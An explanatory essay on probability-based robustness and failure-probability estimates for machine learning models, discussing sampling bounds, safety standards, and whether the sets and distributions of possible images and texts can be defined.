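# Probability-based robustness analysis when the set of possible images or texts cannot be defined

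## What does a probability-based robustness claim say, and what does it need?

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's capacity to keep performing well when its inputs vary. Probability-based robustness analysis estimates how often the model will fail on the inputs it receives in use. Engineers adopted the approach from conventional hardware and software, where a figure such as "fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses" is part of the case for putting a product into service. The estimate requires a set of possible inputs and a probability for each of them. This is a difficulty for photographs and text, because nobody has a list of all the pictures a camera might take or all the sentences a person might type. Researchers disagree about how much of the analysis still holds without such a list.

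### The terms

A model is a rule that turns an input, such as a camera image, a set of sensor readings or a typed request, into an output. A learning algorithm builds the rule from examples, so no programmer writes it out. Most of the examples here involve classification, in which the output is a label such as "cat" or "No Entry sign". The model errs when its label differs from the correct one.

The input universe is the set of all inputs a system might receive in use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) call this the target population in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*. The input distribution gives the probability that each of those inputs will be the next to arrive. Much of the statistics in this field also assumes that inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that knowing one doesn't help predict the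 next.

Robustness problems include distribution shifts and adversarial examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs people used to build or test a system and those it receives in use. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of traffic signs photographed where it rarely snows, and the same signs in a snowstorm. An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make the model err, often by slightly altering an ordinary one. For instance, noise too faint for a person to see can lead a model to label a mole as a malignant tumour.

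Ben Braiek and Khomh count a model as robust if its performance stays within a permitted tolerance under a specified range of changes to the input. They warn that robustness is hard to assess if the range is unspecified. A probability-based claim must also specify how often each input occurs.

### The failure probability

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the failure probability of a model *f* as a sum:

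$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \Pr(x)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x)$$

Here *X* is the input universe, Pr(*x*) is the probability of the input *x*, and the last factor is 1 if the model errs on *x* and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs on which the model errs. For example, if a universe has four inputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a model that errs on the last two has a failure probability of 0.2, even though it gets half of the inputs wrong.

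As Pai points out, a model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time, so it is either always wrong about a given picture or never wrong about it. The probability therefore comes entirely from which picture turns up next. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the same quantity for classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum where inputs vary continuously. The paper interprets it as a long-run frequency, the share of errors in an endless series of inputs drawn independently from the input distribution.

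The formula needs a set of inputs, a weight for each, and a correct answer for each. The correct answers are easy to overlook, but without them a useless classifier can count as robust. Dong and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture. It has perfect local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input never alter its output.

The weights determine how much a single failure matters. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (written descriptions of the conditions under which a system has to work), recalls a picture of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon. He argues that one such failure does not make the system defective, and that the user may well be satisfied if it errs in only one case out of 10,000. In the formula, the panda picture contributes exactly its own probability, which is practically zero as long as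 nobody is attacking the system. An attack changes the input distribution, and the same picture may then have most of the probability.

### A case with nothing missing

All three ingredients are available for some software. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes an automated test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which he and his colleagues used on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, Ashmore estimates, a 32-core machine could take software whose inputs are three 8-bit integers and three 1-bit flags and test every possible input within 24 hours. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values and a flag has two, so the universe contains 256³ × 2³ inputs, about 134 million.

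The correct answers came from a test oracle, an executable version of the formal specification that computes what the software should do. Ashmore suggests setting the weights by asking people who know the system and looking at data from service. Reliability engineers call the resulting set of weights an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the full run finds 1,000 failing inputs. Although they make up only about seven in a million of the universe, the failure probability is 0.02 if the logs show the sensors at those values for 2% of the operating time. An engineer who distrusts the logs can recalculate the probability with other weights without rerunning any tests. If the software passes on every input, its failure probability is zero under any weights.

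Kang, Lim and colleagues (2009) consider a similar case from nuclear engineering in *Input-profile-based software failure probability quantification for safety signal generation systems*, where the software has to shut a reactor down. The relevant test inputs are the ones that should trigger the shutdown. An engineer can count them because the sensor readings reach the software as discrete digital values. Ashmore does not expect this kind of quantification to be practical for all software, and he notes that it does not account for errors in the requirements themselves.

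### Cats, dogs and the choice of pictures

A worked example of Wiesbrock's changes only the weights. A classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs gets 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90% overall. The customer hires two experienced testers. One picks 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94%. The other picks 900 dogs and 100 cats, and measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so 1,000 random photographs would include about 429 dogs and 571 cats, and the classifier would score 90.7%.

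Both testers counted and labelled correctly. This classifier's score is 95 minus a tenth of the percentage of pictures that show dogs, so anyone who chooses the pictures can get any result from 85% to 95%. The maker has kept the promise if no more than half of the pictures the customer's camera takes show dogs.

Either tester could correct the figure afterwards by weighting the cat and dog results by how often each animal appears in the input photographs. Wiesbrock's ratio of three to four, however, counts animals rather than photographs. Dogs go for walks and many cats stay indoors, so a street camera may well photograph a larger share of dogs than the ratio suggests, and 90.7% would then be too high. The correction also assumes that 85% holds for the dogs this camera photographs, in its light and at its angle. This example covers only two kinds of animal, while Wiesbrock's wider project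 is to model how often each kind of scene occurs in a whole operating environment.

### How many tests a small number takes

When the universe is too large to go through, testers draw a sample. Suppose they draw *n* inputs independently from the input distribution and the model gets every one right. If its failure probability is *p*, it passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

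$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also standard in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a drug trial has had. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.61, which gives Ashmore's figure of 4.61 million tests without a failure for a rate of one in a million.

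Thirty thousand tests is the minimum, and a model that meets the target can easily fail. A model whose true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the target rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without an error. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the size of a test that such a model would usually pass. With a 5% risk of wrongly failing this model and a 5% risk of wrongly passing one that only just misses the target, the formula gives about 315,000 tests.

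For independent random draws, the target rate determines how many tests are necessary. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the derivation, although Dong and colleagues attribute the large samples that such methods need partly to the enormous number of possible images. Not needing that number is a real strength of the approach, but the result depends on the distribution from which the tests are drawn. Thirty thousand tests without a failure on pictures from one distribution bound the failure probability for that distribution, and the cat and dog example shows that this bound may be of little use to a customer whose pictures come from another.

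### What safety standards ask for

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, sorts safety equipment into four safety integrity levels. Each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failure, measured per use for equipment that acts only occasionally and per hour for equipment that runs continuously. The table takes those limits from Goldman and Tsotsos and adds how much testing without a failure each would require under the rule of three.

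| Level | Limit per use | Clean uses needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The bottom right-hand figure is about 34,000 years. Goldman and Tsotsos cite the same limit, one failure in 100 million driving hours, for road vehicles, and one in a billion flight hours for a key aircraft component. They compare these limits with the error rate of the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. That rate was about 1%, even when a model could name five labels and needed only one to be right. They conclude that such a classifier in a self-driving car would make countless mistakes.

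That is surely true, though the comparison is rough because an error on one image is not a dangerous failure, and Goldman and Tsotsos grant that other parts of the car may catch it. Pai works through a case where this distinction makes a large difference. A camera system on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs as a backup to the pilot. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in at most one taxi operation out of 5,000. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. If the misses are independent, the model can miss the sign in one image out of ten and still meet the target, because the chance of seven or more misses is then only about 1 in 20,000.

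This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. The 12 images show the same sign within a few seconds, in the same light, so if low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the model misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, the chance of a missed sign returns to 1 in 10, 500 times the limit. An engineer therefore needs to know both how often hard images occur and whether they occur together.

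Pai accepts that nobody may know the input distribution exactly, in which case the true failure probability can't be calculated and has to be estimated from the error rate on test data. His method requires 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution to put that error rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true probability. For the kind of control software Ashmore discusses, an engineer can check that the distribution is representative against a list of inputs and a log of their frequencies. For photographs and text there is no such list, and a log covers only the inputs already received. It is therefore unclear what a failure probability means when the set of inputs and their weights are missing.

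## Can the set of all possible images or texts be written down?

The failure probability is a sum over the input universe, so somebody has to decide which inputs that universe contains. For a camera, there are at least four candidates. The widest is the set of all pixel arrays, which contains every way of filling the image grid with colour values. Three narrower ones are the pictures a camera could take, the pictures a person would find meaningful, and the pictures that will reach a particular system, such as a camera above a street in Berlin. A short program can define the set of pixel arrays exactly. Nobody has a comparable test for the other three, although they are much closer to what an engineer wants to know about.

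The candidate sets overlap but contain different images. A camera with its lens cap on takes an all-black picture, which few people would call meaningful. A photograph of a dog in Tokyo is meaningful but will never come from the camera in Berlin. An intruder who can write directly to the model's input can send any pixel array.

### Every pixel array

A 1200 by 1200 colour image has 1.44 million pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. That makes 4.32 million values with 256 options each:

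$$256^{1200\times 1200\times 3} = 2^{34{,}560{,}000} \approx 10^{10{,}400{,}000}$$

Goldman and Tsotsos give a looser figure for the same grid, more than 10 to the power of 6 million. Printing the exact number in full would take about 3,500 pages at 3,000 digits a page.

The set is still easy to define, because a membership test only has to check the size of the grid and the range of the values. Listing the members is also simple in principle. Calude and Lewis (2011), in *Is there a universal image generator?*, point out that a program can run through every combination of pixel values. Its output would eventually include photographs of events that have not happened yet, but in practice it would look like the static on an untuned television.

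Calude and Lewis show this with a counting argument about compression. A computer stores a picture as a string of *n* bits, and a compression program replaces it with a shorter string from which it can rebuild the original. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ strings shorter than *n* − *m* bits. Each short string can rebuild only one picture, so fewer than one picture in 2ᵐ can shrink by more than *m* bits. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 32,768 bits, and the share of such images that shrink to half that size is about 2⁻¹⁶³⁸⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁹³². Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to resemble each other, so photographs commonly shrink by a factor of about 2.5 without any loss, which places them in this tiny minority.

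A tester can quickly sample from this set by picking every pixel value at random. But if all arrays had equal weight, the failure probability would describe the model's behaviour on static, which usually has no correct label.

### How many pictures mean something?

Theo Pavlidis, a computer vision researcher, wanted to know how many possible pictures remain after excluding those that are only noise. Other researchers were treating their image collections as representative because they contained millions of pictures. In *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, Pavlidis (2009) counts a picture as meaningful if at least some people would think a camera could have captured it. He concedes that this depends a lot on the observer, and he looks only for a lower bound on the number of such pictures.

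Pavlidis divides a picture into a grid of 9 by 9 blocks, each 60 by 60 pixels. Each block is either empty or shows a sea creature, with five options in all. The 81 blocks vary independently, so there are 5⁸¹ possible pictures, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. A grid of 20 by 20 blocks of the same size makes a picture of 1200 by 1200 pixels. Pavlidis thinks each block could then have ten options, which gives 10⁴⁰⁰ pictures. In an earlier draft, he placed birds in a bright sky instead. A grid of 10 by 10 blocks, each with or without a bird, gave 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰.

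The method does not require a definition of "meaningful". A reader only has to accept that a picture of a seabed with animals on it makes sense wherever the animals are. Without a definition, however, the method cannot give an upper bound, because that would require a decision on every borderline picture. The compression argument gives a rough idea of how high the number could be. If every 1200 by 1200 photograph could be compressed by a factor of 2.5, there would be at most about 10 to the power of 4.2 million of them. The true number could be higher, since grainy photographs compress less. The exponent could be anywhere between 400 and several million.

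Pavlidis tested whether people can distinguish pictures that differ in a single detail, such as one fish on a seabed. He wrote a program that shows two grids side by side with one block changed, and asked several people to find the difference. They took about six seconds on a grid of 6 by 6 blocks with five options for each block. He concludes that people can tell at least 5³⁶ pictures apart, which is more than 10²⁵. The experiment was informal, but anyone can repeat it.

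One of Pavlidis's other figures seems to be wrong. As an example of a count that includes noise, he takes images of 32 by 32 pixels with one bit for each of three colours, which gives 3,072 bits per image and 2³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁹²⁵. Both drafts appear to give 10³⁰⁰, which is closer to the number of black-and-white images of that size (2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸). The error doesn't affect his lower bounds, because he doesn't derive them from this count.

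Pavlidis concludes that research cannot rely on "knowing" all possible images, whether there are 10³⁰ or 10³⁰⁰⁰ of them. They indeed cannot all be listed or tested. But their number is a weaker argument against using a collection of a few million pictures, because the rule of three works for a set of any size. The problem with such a collection is that nobody can say which set it is a random sample of.

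### What could a camera take?

A rule may not be able to replace a list of the photographs. Calude and Lewis argue that no program can generate all and only the "natural-like" images, meaning images that people can readily tell apart. Their proof uses the length of the shortest program that outputs a given picture, which no algorithm can compute in general. It assumes that natural-like images are compressible but not extremely simple.

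The result is weaker for real cameras than it sounds. Its assumption excludes very simple images, such as an all-black picture, which cameras do take. The theorem also covers images of unlimited resolution, whereas the set is finite at any fixed resolution. A program containing the full list could then recognise every member, but nobody can write that program because no one has settled which pictures belong on the list.

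The word "could" is also a problem, because electronic noise in a camera's sensor can shift a reading by almost any amount, although large shifts are extremely unlikely. Strictly speaking, a camera could therefore produce practically any pattern of raw readings, including static. To exclude static, an engineer has to decide how unlikely a picture must be before it counts as impossible. That decision is already a judgement about the input distribution, which was supposed to be defined after the set.

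A single system will receive far fewer pictures than are possible. A street camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes about 9.5 billion in ten years. At the end of that time, anyone can check whether a picture is in the complete log, but none of the pictures exists yet when the safety assessment is done.

### Strings, sentences and messages

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are infinitely many sequences if length is unlimited, but the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, makes the number finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of exactly 20 tokens. A window of 100,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power of 470,000 sequences. A program can check whether a sequence belongs to the set by counting its tokens and looking each one up in the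 vocabulary. As with pixel arrays, almost every sequence in the set is gibberish.

Restricting the set to grammatical texts may not make it possible to write down. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) doubts that grammarians start with a general test of what is well formed. They collect sentences from native speakers, test whether others bewilder them, and look for simple rules that cover the results. They also accept sentences that a speaker would find bizarre, such as "This stone is thinking about Vienna". Native speakers themselves are unsure about some phrases, such as "as least as", an example from Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

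A simple cut-off on the probabilities that a language model gives to strings fails to mark the boundary of the possible texts, because a string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on its grammar (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*). GPT-2, an early language model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese and found that the probabilities are informative about grammar when the sentences in a pair express nearly the same message, but separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are unrelated.

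A failure probability should be calculated over the texts that people will send, whether or not they are grammatical. These include texts with typing errors, fragments and lists of search terms, and a useful system has to cope with them.

Suppes (1970), in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages*, tried something similar for one small boy. Adam was about 26 months old, and researchers had recorded eight hours of his speech. Suppes wrote seven rules for building noun phrases and estimated from the recordings how often Adam used each one. One rule allows another adjective to join an adjective phrase, with a probability of 0.0581 each time. An adjective phrase therefore contains exactly *n* adjectives with probability

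$$0.0581^{\,n-1}\times 0.9419$$

There is no longest phrase, and the probabilities for every number of adjectives *n* add up to 1. Five adjectives in a row have a probability of about one in 93,000. An infinite set can therefore be defined exactly, with a probability for every member.

However, the weights were not very accurate, even though the vocabulary had only 673 words and Suppes had the recordings. Adam used two nouns in a row, as in "Adam hat", 231 times, while the grammar predicted about 114. Suppes reports that a standard statistical test rejects the fit, although the grammar ranked the most common types of phrase in roughly the right order.

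### Chomsky's objection

In 1969 Noam Chomsky called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion under any known interpretation. As Norvig reads him, his main argument was that a sentence nobody has ever said must have probability zero, and that such probabilities cannot describe language because people say new sentences all the time.

Norvig replies that a model can reserve some probability for strings missing from its training text, a technique known as smoothing. He tested this on an example from Chomsky, who in 1957 contrasted the grammatical but nonsensical "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, and claimed that neither had ever occurred in an English speaker's experience. Norvig trained a crude model on books from 1800 to 1954, so it couldn't have seen Chomsky's sentence. The model assigned the grammatical version a probability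 about 10,000 times higher than the reverse. The ratio was 200,000 in an earlier model by Pereira, trained on newspaper text.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, thinks this reply misses Chomsky's broader point. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1969), Chomsky attacked what he took to be a "narrowly Humean" account of language learning, in which people learn associations between sentences and stimuli. Hao takes him to mean that probabilities are useless without a theory of how learners generalise beyond what they have heard. Every language model generalises in some way, so on this reading Chomsky and his critics largely agree.

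Quine's answer is more helpful for failure probabilities. Chomsky had said that the probability of his producing a given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of a given Japanese one. Quine objected that such a probability must refer to circumstances, just as solubility would be a pointless idea if it meant the chance of dissolving whether or not the substance was in water. Similarly, "Where is my parcel?" is a common message to a delivery company's chatbot but a rare one to a hospital's.

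A new text can therefore have a useful probability under a language model, which spreads probability over all strings, including gibberish. These probabilities depend on the model's training text. Norvig's and Pereira's ratios for the same two sentences differ by a factor of 20, and the delivery company could not use either ratio to work out how often to expect either sentence.

### Legal inputs

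An engineer could also define which inputs the system has to handle, instead of trying to find out which ones will arrive. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who study attacks on machine learning, call for such a definition in their 2017 blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They explain that testing can give a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failures, but that security calls for an upper bound. Verification methods are meant to prove an upper bound, but the ones they review cover only the surroundings of particular known inputs. Nobody can list all the inputs whose surroundings need checking, because that would require imagining every natural input of the future.

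Goodfellow and Papernot conclude that verification first requires a set of legal inputs, those the model ought to classify correctly. They note that this set is often much larger than a test set, and that many ordinary programs, such as compilers, also have undefined behaviour on some inputs. Compiler developers can exclude those cases from their guarantees because the programming language's rules identify many of them.

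The maker of a cat and dog classifier could similarly declare that the legal inputs are photographs of exactly one cat or one dog. This definition is clear enough for a contract, but applying it automatically requires a program that recognises cats and dogs, which is the classifier's own task. People can check a sample, although they will disagree about unclear cases, such as a tail visible behind a sofa. An operational design domain instead describes the conditions of use, such as the weather, but doesn't specify which pictures those conditions produce.

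The classifier will also receive pictures outside the legal set. If someone shows it a pizza, it still answers "cat" or "dog", and both answers are wrong. The engineer has to choose how such pictures count towards the failure probability. Suppose 2% of the pictures show neither animal, and the classifier errs on 5% of the others. The failure probability is 5% if the engineer leaves out the pictures with neither animal, 6.9% if every answer to them counts as an error, and 4.9% if they are included but no answer to them counts as an error. A "neither" label would give the pizza a correct answer, but the maker would then have to define and test a category that covers everything else in the world.

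### Things that do not exist yet

New objects and new words don't enlarge the sets of pixel arrays or token sequences. A picture of an electric scooter lying across a pavement was a valid pixel array in 1990, and "covid test" was a valid string in 2018. They change which members people recognise and which ones they send. A panel of careful readers in 2018 would probably have classed "covid test" as gibberish, but two years later people typed it routinely. Similarly, Chomsky chose his sentence because nobody had used it, but linguists have repeated it ever since, which is why Norvig stopped his training text at 1954.

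A membership test for meaningful or likely inputs goes out of date as new things appear, even if it was perfect at first. The engineer can revise it, but the failure probability also has to cover the period before the revision.

### Size and definition are separate problems

The size of a set does not determine whether it can be defined exactly. The set of all pixel arrays is enormous and Suppes's set of noun phrases is infinite, yet both have exact definitions. A small set can still be badly defined. If two people pick out the meaningful photographs from the same 100, they may well choose different ones.

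Even a precise definition of a set may not provide a usable test for what belongs to it. Calude and Lewis consider an exactly defined set, all strings that a program of at most *k* bits can output. The set is small for small *k* because there are few short programs. But no single algorithm can decide, for every *k* and every string, whether the string belongs to the set, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

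More computing power makes a large set easier to handle, but it won't settle what belongs in the set. Pavlidis allows that a collection may be representative if its maker can specify the kind of image it covers, such as numerical digits. Narrowing the task this way reduces the number of pictures but may not make them easy to define. Calude and Lewis recall Douglas Hofstadter's essay on the letter "A", in which he observes that the recognisable examples have no single feature in common and that designers keep inventing new ones. Software that reads only capital letters would still have to handle these new designs.

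## Can inputs be given probabilities without a defined set?

Probability theory requires a set, but the set can be much larger than the collection of inputs a system will ever receive. In the standard theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933, a probability model has three parts. The sample space is the set of all possible outcomes. Events are the subsets of it that have a probability, such as "the picture shows a dog" or "the model errs". The measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole sample space. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The same rule applies to infinite sequences of events, no two of which can happen together.

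For a camera, the sample space can be the set of all pixel arrays. An engineer can then define probabilities without deciding which arrays are possible photographs, because arrays that never occur can have a probability of zero. The engineer still has to choose the probabilities, and probability theory places almost no limits on that choice. A measure that puts all the probability on one black picture satisfies the axioms just as well as one that matches the images a camera records on a street in Berlin.

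The sample space can also be tiny. For the statistician Ronald Fisher, a probability describes only how a population divides into two classes (*On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, 1922). An engineer could use just two outcomes, "the model errs" and "the model is right", without mentioning pictures. A failure probability of 0.02 is then a complete probability model. However, the engineer can't use it to work out the 0.02, or to adjust that number when the camera moves to another street. Wiesbrock's cat and dog score could be recalculated for a new customer only because it had separate error rates for the two animals. A finer sample space allows more of these adjustments but needs more weights.

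### Equal weights

An engineer who knows nothing about the weights cannot make them all equal if the list of strings is infinite. Suppose every string has the same probability *c*. The probabilities must add up to 1, but if *c* = 0, they add up to 0, and if *c* > 0, any collection of more than 1/*c* strings has a total above 1.

Some mathematicians drop the rule that probabilities add across infinitely many separate outcomes, which allows a kind of uniform distribution over all strings. Every finite collection of strings then has a probability of zero, including everything people will ever type. Unequal weights can give these collections a positive probability while keeping the rule, as in Suppes's treatment of noun phrases.

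Equal weights become possible again if the strings have to fit into a language model's context window, but they are of little use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, about 99.998% of all sequences fill the window completely, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 50,000. A message as short as "Where is my parcel?" has almost no chance of being drawn. If the developer doubles the window, nearly all the probability moves to sequences that were too long for the old version.

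### The choice of scale

Equal weights on a continuous range give different answers on different scales. Suppose a camera's exposure time runs from 1 to 100 milliseconds, and the model fails on exposures shorter than 10 milliseconds because the pictures are too dark. An engineer who spreads the probability evenly over the milliseconds gets a failure probability of 9/99, or about 9%.

Photographers often count exposure in stops, where each stop doubles the light. There are as many doublings between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, so giving every stop equal probability puts 50% on exposure times between 1 and 10. This is the same as spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the exposure time. Spreading it evenly over the shutter speed, which is 1 divided by the exposure time, puts 91% on the same range.

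| Scale with equal weights | Whole range | Range where the model fails | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time (milliseconds) | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Stops above the shortest exposure | 0 to 6.64 | 0 to 3.32 | 50% |
| Shutter speed (per second) | 10 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 91% |

The camera, the model and the failing pictures are the same in every row. Each calculation assumes a particular distribution of exposures, although it appears to assume nothing. Comparing these distributions with a log of the camera's actual exposures would show which, if any, is close.

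Fisher raised the same objection to a postulate of Thomas Bayes, who wanted to estimate an unknown proportion *p* from a sample and treated all values of *p* as equally probable beforehand. Fisher replaced *p* with an angle θ, where sin θ = 2*p* − 1. The angle measures the same thing, but giving equal weights to its values leads to a different result. For a model that has passed 30,000 tests without a failure, equal weights for *p* give an expected failure probability of about 1 in 30,000, while equal weights for θ give about 1 in 60,000. The rule of three avoids this choice because its derivation uses only how often a clean run would happen at each value of *p* and gives the values themselves no weights.

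Giving categories equal weights has a similar problem. Fisher pointed out that people can draw an irrelevant distinction, which then changes the result. If a classifier errs on 5% of cats and 15% of dogs, equal weights give a failure probability of 10%. If an engineer splits the dogs into large and small ones, with an error rate of 15% for both, equal weights for the three categories give 11.7%.

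### Drawing without listing

The best reply to these difficulties is that nobody has to choose the weights, because random draws from the input distribution already include common inputs more often than rare ones.

The street camera in Berlin produces about 2.6 million pictures a day. The operator can number yesterday's pictures, pick 1,000 with a random number generator and have people label them. If the model errs on 50, the day's estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The operator can make this estimate without defining what counts as a possible photograph or stating the probability of any single picture.

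This argument refutes the claim that a failure probability is meaningless unless someone can list the possible inputs, but it requires a way to draw at random from the right set. The operator can draw at random from yesterday's numbered pictures, but not from next year's, which don't exist yet. Few large image collections came from random draws of this kind. The operator could run the system for a month and treat the incoming pictures as the draws, but this only helps with next year's pictures if they come from the same distribution.

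### Fisher's infinite population

In Fisher's general description of such cases, the statistician constructs a "hypothetical infinite population" and regards the data as a random sample from it. When people say that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on five, they mean that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives if the die stayed in its original condition, although a real die would wear out.

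We can define the population without listing its members, because it consists of whatever the same causes would go on producing. Fisher therefore sees nothing false in treating any set of independent measurements as a random sample from an infinite population. For a street camera's pictures from July, the population would be all the pictures it would take if the same street, lens and weather continued indefinitely. The failure probability in that population is as meaningful as the one-in-six chance for the die. It is less certain that the pictures are independent, since at 30 pictures a second, consecutive pictures will often show the same objects.

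But the customer also needs the camera to work in January. Fisher thought every practical statistician must often ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" For a die, throws made with the die "in its original condition" are a good enough answer. For the camera, the relevant conditions might include the height of the sun, the local dogs and the roadworks. The operator can't hold these constant and may not know which of them affect the model.

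In *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925), Fisher accepted that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needs "a more precise logical specification" than the phrase contains, as does random sampling. His practical safeguard in 1922 was to describe the population with a few parameters, such as a mean and a standard deviation, and then test how well this description fits the data. That works for a single measurement such as exposure time, but a distribution over whole colour pictures, each with millions of values, is much harder to specify or check.

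### Is there a true distribution?

Some researchers deny that there is a true distribution to draw from, at least when the data are about people. Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue this in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their position has changed across versions. The title of a 2024 workshop paper, *Five reasons against assuming a data-generating distribution in Machine Learning*, is not limited to data about people. Another version, *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*, argues that researchers should not treat such distributions uncritically. The 2026 paper adds that the usual way of talking about them does harm in social settings.

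Höltgen and Williamson argue that a roulette wheel seems to have true probabilities because extra information hardly ever improves a bet. They accept that a data-generating distribution is a useful idealisation for such devices, and for computer programs that produce pseudo-random numbers. A person's risk of lung cancer, however, changes with every fact that the calculation takes into account, such as age, country, smoking or diet. With enough facts, the group of people who share them shrinks to one. Höltgen and Williamson argue that quantum physics doesn't solve this problem, since nobody could calculate the quantum probability of an everyday event even if the world is fundamentally random.

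Höltgen and Williamson argue that defining the true distribution as the complete record of a population still requires someone to choose the population, for instance by deciding whether the record covers 10 years or 20. They tested how much this choice matters by training pairs of models to predict incomes from census data in the four largest US states. One model in each pair learned from 2017 data, and the other from 2014 to 2017 data. For the well-tuned models, about one in ten predictions for 2018 differed by at least 10% between the two, although their overall accuracy was almost the same.

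They also describe a bank whose records include three people with the same very favourable profile, two of whom failed to repay a loan. Based on the complete record, the probability of default for this profile would be two-thirds, but refusing the next such applicant for that reason would be foolish. The bank wants a general pattern, such as the link between higher incomes and fewer defaults.

These examples concern outcomes that are uncertain even when the input is known. A clear photograph of a dog has a settled label, so this part of the argument matters less for image classifiers. The dependence on a chosen population still applies to them, as the July camera example shows. That dependence may be even more important for chatbots, because the messages they receive are human behaviour.

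### A population that someone has to name

Höltgen and Williamson propose replacing the distribution with a finite population that the engineer must specify. Each recorded input in it counts once, so the failure probability is the share of inputs on which the model errs. For the street camera, the population could be the 9.5 billion pictures it will take in ten years.

A tester can then draw conclusions from a sample by counting possible selections, without assigning a probability to any picture. Suppose the tester picks 30,000 pictures from a pool of 60,000 and finds no errors. If the pool contained five pictures on which the model errs, fewer than one in 32 of the possible selections would miss all five. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the other half contains at most four failures.

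Höltgen and Williamson prove a similar result for learning, by adapting a standard theorem of Vladimir Vapnik's. Take a pool of *l* + *k* examples with one of two labels each, and pick *l* of them for training. The learning algorithm chooses from a class of models with VC dimension *h*, which is the largest number of examples that these models can label in every possible combination. Each model has one error rate on the training examples and another on the remaining *k*. For *k* ≥ *l* > 2/ε, the share of all possible picks in which these two rates differ by more than ε for at least one model is less than

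$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}$$

With *h* = 10, ε = 0.1 and 42,000 training examples, the bound is about 1%. So in nearly all the possible picks, every model's error rate on the remaining examples is within ten percentage points of its training error rate. The bound is useless for large neural networks because their VC dimension is far too high, but the theorem it replaces has the same limitation.

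The theorem covers only examples in the pool, so if the pool ends in July, the theorem doesn't apply to a picture taken the following January. To include January's pictures in the pool, the tester would have to be able to pick them before they exist.

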